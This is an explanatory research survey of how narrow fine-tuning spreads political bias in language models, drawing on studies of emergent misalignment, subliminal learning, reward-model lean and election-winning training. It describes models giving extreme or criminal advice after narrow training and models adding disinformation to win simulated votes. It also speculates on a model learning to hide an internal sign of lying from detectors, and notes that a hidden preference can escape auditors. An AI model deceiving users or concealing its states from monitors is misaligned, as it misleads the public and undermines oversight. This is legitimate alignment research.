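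A language model used as a judge might misclassify answers as left or right, so the researchers turned 159 questions into forced choices between a right-leaning and a left-leaning option, which a simple program can score. The copy trained on right-leaning economics chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time, and the copy trained on left-leaning economics chose it 84% of the time. The researchers also compared the models' answers to 1,506 Pew Research Center survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. The original model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 0.047, on a scale where 1 means identical answers. Training on right-leaning economics reduced this difference to 0.008, and training on left-leaning economics increased it to 0.072.

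Several other checks support the result. Scores on 46 neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly moved after economics training. The political copies scored within one percentage point of the original model's 94.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the training had not simply damaged the model. A version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights shifted in the same directions, but only by −0.04 and 0.09.

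Scores on the neutral questions did move in the food-safety experiment, where the judge scored answers from rigorous to credulous. One copy of the model had learned accurate advice in scientific prose, and another had learned accurate advice in the tone of a wellness magazine. Their scores moved by 0.27 in opposite directions on the same 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills. It's hard to say what a rigorous view of jigsaw puzzles would be, so the judge was probably scoring tone. Tone could affect the judge's political scores too, but it can't affect the forced choices, where a model replies with a single letter.

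Some of the spread may be simple word association. The researchers asked the models about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose right over left 44.5% of the time, the right-economics copy 49% and the left-economics copy 36%. Choices between east and west didn't change. Economic views give no reason to prefer one physical direction, so the training seems to have affected choices linked to politics only by the words "left" and "right".

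The researchers also built datasets that a business might use. Training on 62 answers to practical finance questions produced about three quarters of the shift produced by the corresponding economics set. Fifty answers on workplace policy, which treated individual complaints as signs of systemic problems, moved GPT-4.1 left by 0.15 on average, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics set did. A company that trained a human resources assistant on such answers could end up with one that leans left on criminal justice. However, the researchers wrote this slant into the answers, and a real company's records might contain less of it.

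All these results come from a workshop paper that used mainly one model. The confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so another run on the same data could give somewhat different figures. The researchers did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

### Training compared with showing examples

The second measure, amplification, is the fine-tuned copy's shift minus the shift of a prompted model. For the prompted model, the researchers gave the original GPT-4.1 five question-and-answer pairs from the training set and told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics.

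Training on right-leaning economics data moved the model's views on economics by −0.23, almost the same as the −0.22 from putting five examples in the prompt. The two methods differed more on other topics. Averaged across the ten topics, training moved the model by about −0.2, while prompting moved it by only −0.01. With left-leaning data, the averages were about 0.20 for training and 0.15 for prompting, so training amplified the shift mainly when the data leaned right. GPT-4.1 leans slightly left before any training, which may be why a few right-leaning examples in the prompt have so little effect outside economics.

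Graham and colleagues suggest that developers can prompt a model with a few examples to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will push it. Their figures support this for the left-leaning economics data but not for the right-leaning data. On criminal justice, the model prompted with right-leaning examples moved 0.11 to the left, whereas training on the full set moved it 0.31 to the right.

The comparison also varies the number of examples, because the trained copy learned from 200 and the prompted model saw five. Putting all 200 in the prompt would show how much of the gap comes from training itself.

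### Extreme answers and loosened restraint

The most alarming results come from two sets of 85 prompts meant to draw out hard-right views, such as race science, and hard-left views, such as support for revolutionary violence. The judge scored each answer from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme). Many of these prompts are leading, and some present a bigoted claim as something the user and the model already agree on, so the researchers also asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [X]?", mostly about ethnic and social groups, and measured the share of extreme answers.

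| Training data | Hard-right test | Hard-left test | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right economics, academic tone | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Right economics, assistant tone | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Balanced economics, academic tone | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Left economics, academic tone | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Left economics, assistant tone | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0% |
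| Right-coded music | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Left-coded music | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |

The open questions are better evidence than the leading prompts because they don't invite extreme replies, but the results varied a lot from question to question. The right-economics copy gave extreme answers 70% of the time when asked for its opinion of Jewish people, and never when asked about gay marriage or women in leadership. With only eight questions, the confidence interval around its overall rate of 28% runs from 7% to 48%.

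The label "extreme" also covers a wide range of claims. The paper's examples from the right-economics copy include the claim that differences in behaviour between racial groups are substantially heritable, but also the claim that low-skilled immigration lowers native workers' wages, an ordinary position in immigration debates.

The copy trained on balanced economics data scored 0.28 on the hard-right test, the same as the right-economics copy, and moved slightly to the right on all ten topics (by about 0.05 on average). Graham and colleagues take this to mean that balanced economics still has right-wing implications for a model that starts on the left. The breadth scores fit a simpler explanation, which is that training a slightly left-leaning model to weigh both sides should move it to the middle, and this counts as a move to the right on the measure. On held-back economics questions, the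 original model scored 0.54 and the balanced copy scored 0.50, the midpoint of the scale.

Gemma fits this explanation too. The balanced data moved it further right than the right-leaning data did (−0.06 against −0.04), but both trained copies were still left of the midpoint. On forced choices, the right-leaning data had the larger effect.

A move to the middle doesn't explain the hard-right score. But when the researchers repeated that test with five answers per prompt instead of three, the two copies' scores diverged, with the right-economics copy at 0.40 and the balanced copy at 0.29. The original model scored 0.14. The balanced copy also gave no extreme answers to the open questions. It may have learned to treat every prompt, even one with a racist premise, as a debate with two reasonable sides.

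The second awkward result is that the right-economics copy became more extreme on both tests, with its score rising by 0.20 on the hard-left test and 0.19 on the hard-right test. Gaining right-wing views would not explain why it became more willing to defend revolutionary violence. Perhaps fine-tuning also weakened the earlier training that makes GPT-4.1 decline to argue for extreme positions.

The assistant-tone copies help separate the effect of the positions from the effect of the tone. They learned the same positions in the usual chatbot style, and their scores rose almost entirely on their own side. The right-economics copy rose by 0.20 on the hard-right test and 0.03 on the hard-left one, and the left-economics copy rose only on the hard-left test. This suggests that the positions determined the direction of the shift, while the academic tone made the copies less restrained in both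 directions. This may be because academic writing is further from the style in which the model was trained to be careful.

Weaker restraint can't fully explain the shift, because it would move the left and right copies in the same direction, and they moved far apart on forced choices. Restraint also weakened only on certain subjects. On 40 prompts where users described delusions or dangerous plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, the academic-tone left and right copies pushed back slightly more than the original model (0.82 versus 0.74, where 1 is full pushback).

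### Imitating a type of writer

The leading explanation for the direction of the shift is that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and imitates that person on other topics. During pretraining, a model learns which opinions tend to appear together. For example, writers who argue against capital gains tax are more likely than average to support tough sentencing. Fine-tuning could make the 200 economics answers more probable by changing only what the model writes about economics, but it may take a smaller change to the weights to make everything this type of writer would say more probable.

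The music results fit this explanation well. In the right-coded answers, an imagined working-class conservative prefers country music to hip-hop and wants children to hear lyrics that "aren't filthy". Training on 100 of these answers had a larger effect on the hard-right test than training on 200 answers about economic policy, perhaps because the music answers reveal more about the writer. Another set of music answers imitated a snobbish lover of classical music. The copy trained on it moved right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on the environment (0.08), which fits a caricature of a professor better than any party.

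The way the researchers produced the data may have contributed to the shift in views. They told a language model to write the economics answers as a particular kind of economist, so all 200 answers came from one consistent character, unlike writing collected from real economists.

An informal experiment posted on an online forum offers similar evidence. The experimenter had a language model rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. The same model then rated nearly all the rewrites politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After training on them, GPT-4.1 became markedly more authoritarian on the Political Compass Test. The shift was smaller when half the excerpts kept their original wording. Style alone seems to have changed the model's political attitudes. But Kamal and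 colleagues found that fine-tuning by itself shifts compass scores, and such an unusual style might also make a model less restrained. Excerpts rewritten in the style of a left-wing politician would have been a useful comparison.

Training on sports preferences gave a weaker result. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on about a hundred examples each of naming a favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from coastal states, and the other learned to name teams from the American South. Terry predicted the coastal copy would become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative. Both copies' answers to nine political questions changed from the original model's, but they changed in similar ways and without a clear partisan direction. Both copies sometimes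 rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original had answered 9, and both supported abortion more than the original did.

When Terry asked the copies to explain their ratings, they often contradicted themselves. In one reply, the Southern copy explained a rating of 1 for gay marriage by calling marriage equality a basic human right. Terry suggests that the copies may have just learned to express opinions, or may have become less coherent. Either would explain why both copies changed in the same way. A team's name is also weaker evidence about a person than a paragraph on what children should listen to. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the explanation, but it shows that a model's political answers can change without a change in its ideology.

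### Evidence from emergent misalignment

Harmful behaviour can also spread from narrow training data. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on code with hidden security flaws and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called the effect emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

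Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each linked to a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the harmful training and increased each one in the original model. They named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona". Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and reducing it suppressed such answers in the misaligned copies. This is direct evidence that a model can carry a narrow lesson into other subjects by imitating a type of character, at least for harmful behaviour.

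Others think the new training weakens restraints the model learned earlier. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: one with only pretraining, one further trained as an assistant, and that assistant version after more training on insecure code. The first and third gave a similarly high probability to a reply expressing a wish to kill dangerous humans, while the second gave it a much lower one. Giordani concludes that training on insecure code eroded the assistant training and let older behaviour return.

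An experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against erosion as a full explanation. They repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion alone also can't explain the political results, because it would return the left and right copies to the same pretrained model. Erosion better explains why both copies became more extreme on both tests.

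The two mechanisms can operate together. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful advice. Features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" characters became more active, while features linked to refusals and the assistant's identity became less active.

Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. Language models also wrote or reworded most of the data in the political experiments. A party that trained a chatbot on its members' own speeches might therefore shift the chatbot's views on other topics less than these experiments suggest.

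Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, they measured how close 822 test prompts were to the harmful training data. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers from the trained model, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as medical advice as computer code, roughly halved the misalignment. They argue that if training had simply switched the model to an evil character, that character should appear everywhere. When they told models to be evil without fine-tuning them, harmfulness showed no consistent relation to distance.

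This is a good argument against a complete change of character, but a weaker one against a partial change that some prompts bring out more than others. The comparison with the evil prompt also varied between models. In Olmo 3.1, an open model, the prompted character faded with distance almost exactly as the trained behaviour did (−0.66 and −0.65). The uneven political shifts fit both accounts. The right-economics copy moved most on criminal justice, less on cultural taste and hardly at all on jigsaw puzzles. Measuring how far each topic lies from the economics data inside GPT-4.1 would test the distance account on politics, but would require access to the model's internal activity.

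### Confining the shift to one topic

A party might want an AI tax adviser that is partisan on taxes but whose other answers stay the same. The easiest method is to add ordinary training data. Graham and colleagues mixed each economics set with an equal number of generic assistant examples, such as programming and how-to questions. The copy of GPT-4.1 trained on left-wing economics kept about half of its average shift and still leaned left on all ten topics. The average shift of the copy trained on right-wing economics fell to −0.02, and it shifted reliably only on the environment and science. Adding ordinary data therefore worked much better when the trained lean went against GPT-4.1's own.

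Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, tried to block the spread inside the model. They used the left and right answers of Chen and colleagues to train pairs of copies of four small open models, one pair for each of the six topics. They then compared the activity of individual neurons, the small units whose outputs the model combines to produce text. For neuron $i$, the score for a pair is

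$$S_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}[j]-a_i^{\text{left}}[j]\right)^2}$$

where $a_i[j]$ is the neuron's activity at text fragment $j$ and $T$ is the total number of fragments. A high score means that the neuron behaves differently in the left and right copies. The researchers selected about 5% of neurons per topic and called those selected for all six topics general political neurons. These made up about 4.35% of all neurons, so nearly nine tenths of the neurons selected for one topic were common to all six.

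To test whether these neurons affect a model's politics, Zhang and colleagues copied the neurons' activity from a right-leaning version of the model into the original as it wrote its answers. The answers shifted to the right across topics. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mainly changed answers on that topic.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models again with the weights of the general neurons frozen. They report that this reduced the spread to other topics by about 20%. For Llama 3.1 8B, that corresponds to a fall in the average spread score from 0.63 to 0.42, or about a third in relative terms. The reduction ranged from about half after training on crime to 8% after training on science. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't help, so the general neurons do account for part of the spread, but most of it remained when they were frozen. Some of the general neurons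 may also respond to GPT-4's habits of phrasing for each side, since it wrote the left and right answers on all six topics.

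## Do evolved and learned systems inherit the partisanship of people?

In the fine-tuning experiments, someone chose the slanted examples. People often favour their own side without anyone training them to, and an AI system might too. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that it would not, because human partisanship comes from an evolutionary history that an artificial mind doesn't share.

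### Four would-be chiefs

Yudkowsky imagines four equally competent people, twenty thousand years ago, who each hope to become tribal chief. One says openly that he wants the perks. A modest candidate wants to help the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else. A self-deceived candidate also wants to help, and honestly but wrongly believes he would do far better than the others. A liar wants the perks but claims she would do better than the others.

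People have no reason to support a candidate who admits he wants the perks, and a modest candidate has nothing special to promise them. A liar can make a special promise, but people evolved to detect lies. A self-deceived candidate can make the same promise and believe it, so he wins the most support. A mutation that led to this kind of self-deception would therefore tend to spread.

The result is an observer-biased belief, which is sincere but mistaken and favours the believer or the believer's side. Yudkowsky extends the point from personal ability to politics, where people accept a doubtful claim more easily when it helps their own position, and explain away its errors.

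A small model with invented numbers illustrates when sincerity beats lying. Suppose that a candidate who convinces the tribe gains $b$. The tribe catches a liar with probability $d$, in which case she loses the benefit and pays a penalty $k$, so she can expect $b(1-d)-dk$. The self-deceived candidate shows no signs of lying and always gains $b$, but he pays a cost $c$ for acting on a false belief, for example by leading a raid that the tribe can't win. His payoff is $b-c$. Self-deception does better than lying when

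$$b-c>b(1-d)-dk,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad c<d(b+k)$$

With $b=10$, $d=0.5$, $k=4$ and $c=3$, the liar's expected payoff is 3 and the self-deceived candidate gets 7. If the tribe catches only one liar in five, the liar's expected payoff rises to 7.2, slightly more than the self-deceived candidate's. The modest candidate gets 0, so self-deception beats modesty whenever $c$ is less than $b$.

Yudkowsky names three conditions necessary for such beliefs to evolve in AI systems. The systems would have to compete and cooperate with each other, be able to lie or tell the truth, and have the equivalent of a face, some outward sign that varies with what they believe and is hard to fake. In the small model, there is no benefit $b$ to win if systems don't compete for support, and without hard-to-fake signs, $d$ is zero and lying always beats self-deception.

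Yudkowsky thought that this context "couldn't happen by accident" and that creating it on purpose would be extremely reckless. Without it, he expected an artificial mind to be as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of "an arbitrarily selected tadpole" as in its own favour. He allowed that a malfunction is more likely to affect something inside the system than a tadpole, as when an AI starts to value its internal indicator of success instead of success itself. But he saw no reason for such a fault to grow into the elaborate self-regard of a human politician.

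He also considered developers who produce an AI by artificial selection. They could test each version alone on cognitive problems and keep those that solved them best. The versions would have no audience to win over, so self-deception would give them no advantage.

### The biological theory and its critics

The evolutionary half of this argument goes back at least to 1976, when the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They argue that self-deception lets people avoid the cues that would reveal a conscious lie, spares them the mental effort of lying, and can reduce the punishment if others discover the deception. The small model leaves out the last two advantages, so it may understate the case for self-deception.

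Self-deception seems to require a person to know the truth and not know it at the same time. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind keeps some processes separate, such as conscious and unconscious memories, so a person can hold accurate information without consciously consulting it.

*Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) found some support for the theory. Observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. This fits the success of the self-deceived candidate for chief, but it doesn't show that overconfidence evolved to help people deceive others, since observers who know little about someone may treat confidence as a sign of ability.

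Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, calls the theory powerful but overapplied. He accepts that self-deception can help when an audience is trying to detect deception, but rejects the idea that people also need false beliefs to motivate themselves, because a mind could get the same benefit by changing its rule for when to act. Similarly, a developer can make an AI agent bolder by lowering the chance of success it requires before acting, while keeping its estimate of that chance accurate.

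Pinker also distinguishes self-deception from error. Self-deception requires an accurate representation alongside the inaccurate one. A language model that repeats a party's false claim about tax may have only the inaccurate one, in which case it is mistaken rather than self-deceived.

McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object in *Protesting too much* that the theory neglects how credible self-deceived speakers are. If everyone knows that candidates overrate themselves, listeners should discount even a sincere boast. In the small model this would reduce $b$, perhaps below the harm from the false belief.

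Harnad (2011) asks why unconscious robots would misinform themselves in order to misinform others. He thinks the real puzzle is what consciousness does, which the theory doesn't explain. But the formula for the would-be chiefs doesn't involve consciousness. If a robot's lies leave traces that others can read and punish, a robot with convenient false beliefs could do better than one that lies. So Harnad's question is a weaker reason to expect unbiased machines than Yudkowsky's point that nobody has put machines through the relevant selection.

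### Learning from people who did evolve

Yudkowsky was writing about minds that programmers design or breed. A language model lacks humans' evolutionary history, but it learns from text written by people who have it. To predict a political party's pamphlets well, a model has to predict the party's inflated claims about its own competence, so it can learn to reproduce those claims without ever competing for support.

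Unlike the self-deceived candidate, who overrates himself, a model trained on a party's pamphlets overrates the party, which has no connection to the model's own interests. Yudkowsky's argument is still a reason to doubt that an AI would spontaneously favour itself, but it is not a reason to expect an AI trained on human writing to be free of human partisanship.

Language models can write speeches in which an evil machine justifies itself to humans, because the text they learn from includes stories about such machines. Yudkowsky listed these machines among film clichés about AI, and his claim that a real AI would not make such speeches therefore needs qualifying.

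### How 19 models describe famous people

If models get their politics from text and their developers, their leanings should differ between languages and between companies. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) looked for such differences in 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East.

The researchers selected 3,991 politically relevant people from a database of figures with Wikipedia pages. Everyone selected was born in 1850 or later, lived until at least 1920, and had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages. They asked each model to describe each person in every one of those languages it supported. A typical request was "Tell me about Edward Snowden", which didn't reveal that the test was political.

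They then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They also labelled the people with 61 political tags, such as a positive or negative view of the European Union, and calculated how favourably each model described the people with each tag. Political questionnaires are unreliable because they ask a model for its opinions, which this method avoids. However, each model rates its own writing, so it might rate slanted descriptions as neutral if it shares their slant.

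The sets of ratings differed mainly along an axis from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Ratings from English, French and Spanish prompts were closer to the progressive end than those from Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompts. Two models made for Arabic speakers, Jais and Silma, were at the conservative extreme.

The language of the prompt affected how models described the same person. According to Discover's *AI Systems Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators, Say Scientists*, models described Jimmy Lai and Nathan Law, two opponents of the Chinese government, more positively in English than in Chinese. They described the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping more positively in Chinese. Buyl and colleagues also compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The American models were more favourable to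 Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions.

Models from the same country also differed. Among American models prompted in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe, while Baidu's was relatively favourable to China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu aims at the domestic market and Alibaba at an international one.

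The evidence that language matters is strong, because a model keeps the same weights whichever language the user writes in. The evidence about regions is harder to interpret, because the regional averages combine different mixtures of languages. The researchers prompted each model only in the languages it supports, so part of the gap between Arab and Western models could come from the difference between Arabic and English prompts. Comparisons within one country and one language avoid this problem and still show differences between companies.

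It is less clear that these differences reflect the ideology of the companies' staff or owners, as the paper's title says. Buyl and colleagues didn't measure the creators' politics, and they say they didn't try to identify causes because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. They also found that Meta's models resembled Google's, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's resembled xAI's, which would need explaining if Grok's position came from Musk's politics. All 19 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their specific positions may have changed, but the language effect will probably persist as long as Chinese and English texts disagree about Hong Kong.

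### Why did models lean left without anyone intending it?

Most earlier studies placed chatbots on the left of American political scales. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models tended to be further right after pretraining alone and to move left with later training, which suggests that pretraining text doesn't fully explain the lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, therefore examined reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during preference training.

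Researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. They scored the statements with three public reward models trained on ordinary human ratings of answers. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. Preference training with any of these reward models would probably push a chatbot to the left, even if the developer only wanted helpful answers.

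Ordinary ratings combine several things, such as politeness, helpfulness and accuracy, so any of them might be the source of the political lean. Fulay and colleagues tried to isolate accuracy by training new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of the open model Pythia and four datasets of facts, which covered school science, claims about Wikipedia subjects, common misconceptions, and very obvious facts written by language models. They removed the few political items they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward models still preferred left-leaning statements on average.

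One possible explanation is that the left-leaning statements were more often true. In his 2001 book, Yudkowsky imagines a planet whose two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, both want fewer accidents but fight over whether to drive on the right or on the left. If driving on the right is safer, an accurate AI will agree with the Dexters, and a political questionnaire will classify it as one. Similarly, a model that reports climate science accurately may score as left-leaning in the United States. Fulay and colleagues cite research on partisan differences in susceptibility to misinformation and in trust in science, so the explanation is reasonable for some questions.

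But their results by topic don't fit that explanation well. If accuracy caused the lean, the gap should be wide on climate change, where the scientific evidence is strong, and narrower on labour unions, where the parties disagree largely about values. The reward models trained on facts show the opposite. Adding the overall and topic effects in the regression, right-leaning statements scored about 0.07 lower than left-leaning ones on climate change, about 0.23 lower on unions, and about 0.15 higher on the death penalty. The reward models trained on human ratings did have a very large gap on climate change, but their gap was almost as large on animal rights, which is mainly a question of values.

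Both kinds of reward model slightly favoured the right on taxes, so asking only about tax rates would not have revealed their left lean on other topics.

The wording of the datasets might also explain the lean. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements each contain more negative words, a reward model could learn to penalise both. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a very simple model that only used short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on the dataset of obvious facts written by language models, but not on the other three.

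That test could miss a deeper association. Careful factual writing and left-leaning politics may often come from the same kinds of writers in the pretraining text, so that training a model to prefer one makes it prefer the other. Researchers have offered this inferred-writer explanation for the spread of political views after fine-tuning. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. They also used GPT-3.5 to write the political statements, and it may have written better ones for one side. The Pythia models, with at most 6.9 billion weights, were small even in 2024.

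### Training a model to win votes

Preference training resembles the contest between would-be chiefs in one respect, because answers compete for a rater's approval. El and Zou (2025) came much closer to that contest in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained models to win simulated elections.

El and Zou used two open models with about eight billion weights each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. A model received the biography of a real candidate for office and wrote two campaign statements, with written reasoning before each. Twenty simulated voters, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different personalities, commented on the statements and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the majority's choice, including the reasoning that led to it. In a second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the voters' comments. The experiment used 1,024 candidates for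 training and another 1,024 for testing, and a GPT-4o judge checked the test statements for populist rhetoric and disinformation.

| Model and training | Win rate against the original | Populist statements | Statements with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | – | 26.69% | 5.70% |
| Qwen, imitation of winners | 52.41% | 30.01% | 6.97% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 53.04% | 29.87% | 7.23% |
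| Llama, original | – | 23.02% | 5.08% |
| Llama, imitation of winners | 54.16% | 24.45% | 6.41% |
| Llama, with text feedback | 54.87% | 24.97% | 6.41% |

Every trained version won more votes than its original and produced more populism and more disinformation. In one example, the original model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution without saying who threatened it, while both trained versions wrote about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". El and Zou report that such changes appeared even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

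The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look worse than it was for any one model. It pairs a 4.9-point gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, but the gain came from Llama and the increases came from Qwen. The increases are also relative. Qwen's disinformation rose from 5.70% to 6.97% of statements, or about one extra statement in 80.

El and Zou ran similar experiments with sales pitches and social media posts. Harmful content usually rose in these too, but Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to between 5.53% and 6.64%, so winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood. The researchers checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They didn't do this for the elections, so nobody knows whether real voters would reward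 the same rhetoric.

The experiment meets two of Yudkowsky's conditions. The statements compete for support, and the model can write true or false ones. The hard-to-fake signs of belief are missing, because the voters see only text. In the small model of the would-be chiefs, that makes $d$ close to zero, which favours the liar over the self-deceived candidate. Such a contest would be expected to produce more disinformation. But the judge scored only the campaign statements, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would repeat the false claims when asked about the same facts outside a campaign.

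The training also gave the models no permanent side. Each model wrote for whichever candidate it was given, so a model can become more combative for every candidate without itself leaning further left or right.

Developers could supply the missing condition by accident. Suppose a developer found an internal sign of lying, comparable to the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, and then trained a campaign model both to win votes and to avoid triggering that sign. The model might learn to hide the sign or to represent its candidate's inflated claims as true. The second outcome would resemble the sincere mistake of the self-deceived chief. This is speculation, and El and Zou did not test it, but a reasonable attempt to catch lies could be enough to cause it.

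### How a model can pass its preferences to another

Developers often use one language model to write training data for another, so an unintended political bias might pass from model to model. Much of this bias can be visible in the training data, as it was when Chen and colleagues' models learned GPT-4's mild version of right-wing views on science.

A model can also pick up a preference from data that doesn't mention it, which is called subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues studied when it occurs in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The experimenter tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The experimenter then fine-tunes a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining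 lists, without the instruction about cats, and asks for its favourite animal. In some cases the student now says "cat" much more often.

Cloud and colleagues found that teacher and student must start from the same base model. One hypothesis is that tokens, the fragments of text a model works with, are entangled, so that training a student to make certain digits more probable also makes an unrelated word such as "cat" more probable. Which tokens are entangled would depend on the model's weights, and this would explain why the numbers have no such effect on an unrelated model. The need for a shared base model limits accidental spread between rival companies' models, but spread could easily happen when a company trains a new copy of its own model on an older copy's output.

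Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable values to a model, but disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It was strongest when LoRA added a medium number of values. It occurred in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. The title's claim that the effect is only a by-product of LoRA may go too far, since Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI's models using a training service whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

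The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test with a preference for wolves, Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its replies about its favourite animal, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. For a student trained with Qwen's usual prompt, they could remove most of a preference by switching off the LoRA weights at the single word "Qwen".

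This fragility makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to spread a preference, but it could also make a preference hard to find. An auditor who tested the student that preferred wolves with the wrong system prompt would have concluded that it had no such preference. Most of the experiments on partisan training also used LoRA, but Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands. Their results don't show whether a view on tax policy can pass through lists of numbers, and a party that can train on written answers has little reason to try.

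### A group can have a bias that its members lack

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found that a group of copies of a model can prefer one of two options even when the model shows no preference between them when tested alone. A developer who tests only a single copy could therefore miss the group's bias.

The experiments used groups of 24 agents, all copies of one language model. In each interaction, two random agents chose a letter from the same list of ten without seeing each other's choice. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions but no information that it belonged to a larger group. In all four models tested, the whole group eventually settled on one letter. Three of the models took about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also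 reached agreement.

Some letters won much more often than others, although all were equally good. With some models, individual agents already preferred certain letters, while with others the preference appeared only through interaction. For example, when copies of Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M with no memory of earlier games, they chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. By the third interaction they chose M 56.3% of the time, and M usually became the convention.

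The cause was an asymmetry in how agents reacted to failure. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M in 84.8% of cases, while agents that had failed in the reverse order returned to Q in only 45.1%. Each success with M then made M more likely in later games. A test of the agents' first choices can't detect this asymmetry, because it appears only after they have played.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always played the letter the group had rejected. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% in one case with Llama 3 to 67% in one with Llama 2, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q switched to M without any added agents.

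A party that wanted to change the habits of a large population of AI agents might therefore need to control only a few of them, if the model already tended towards the party's preferred convention. However, the experiment differs greatly from politics, because letters have no moral content, all the agents in a group were copies of the same model, and each agent gained by agreeing with whichever agent it met.

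## Who has tried to build a partisan AI system, and what did they get?

Several companies offer chatbots with a declared political purpose, and China's government imposes a political purpose on every chatbot offered to the Chinese public. Outsiders know little about how developers trained these systems, so nearly all the evidence comes from questioning the finished products.

### Grok

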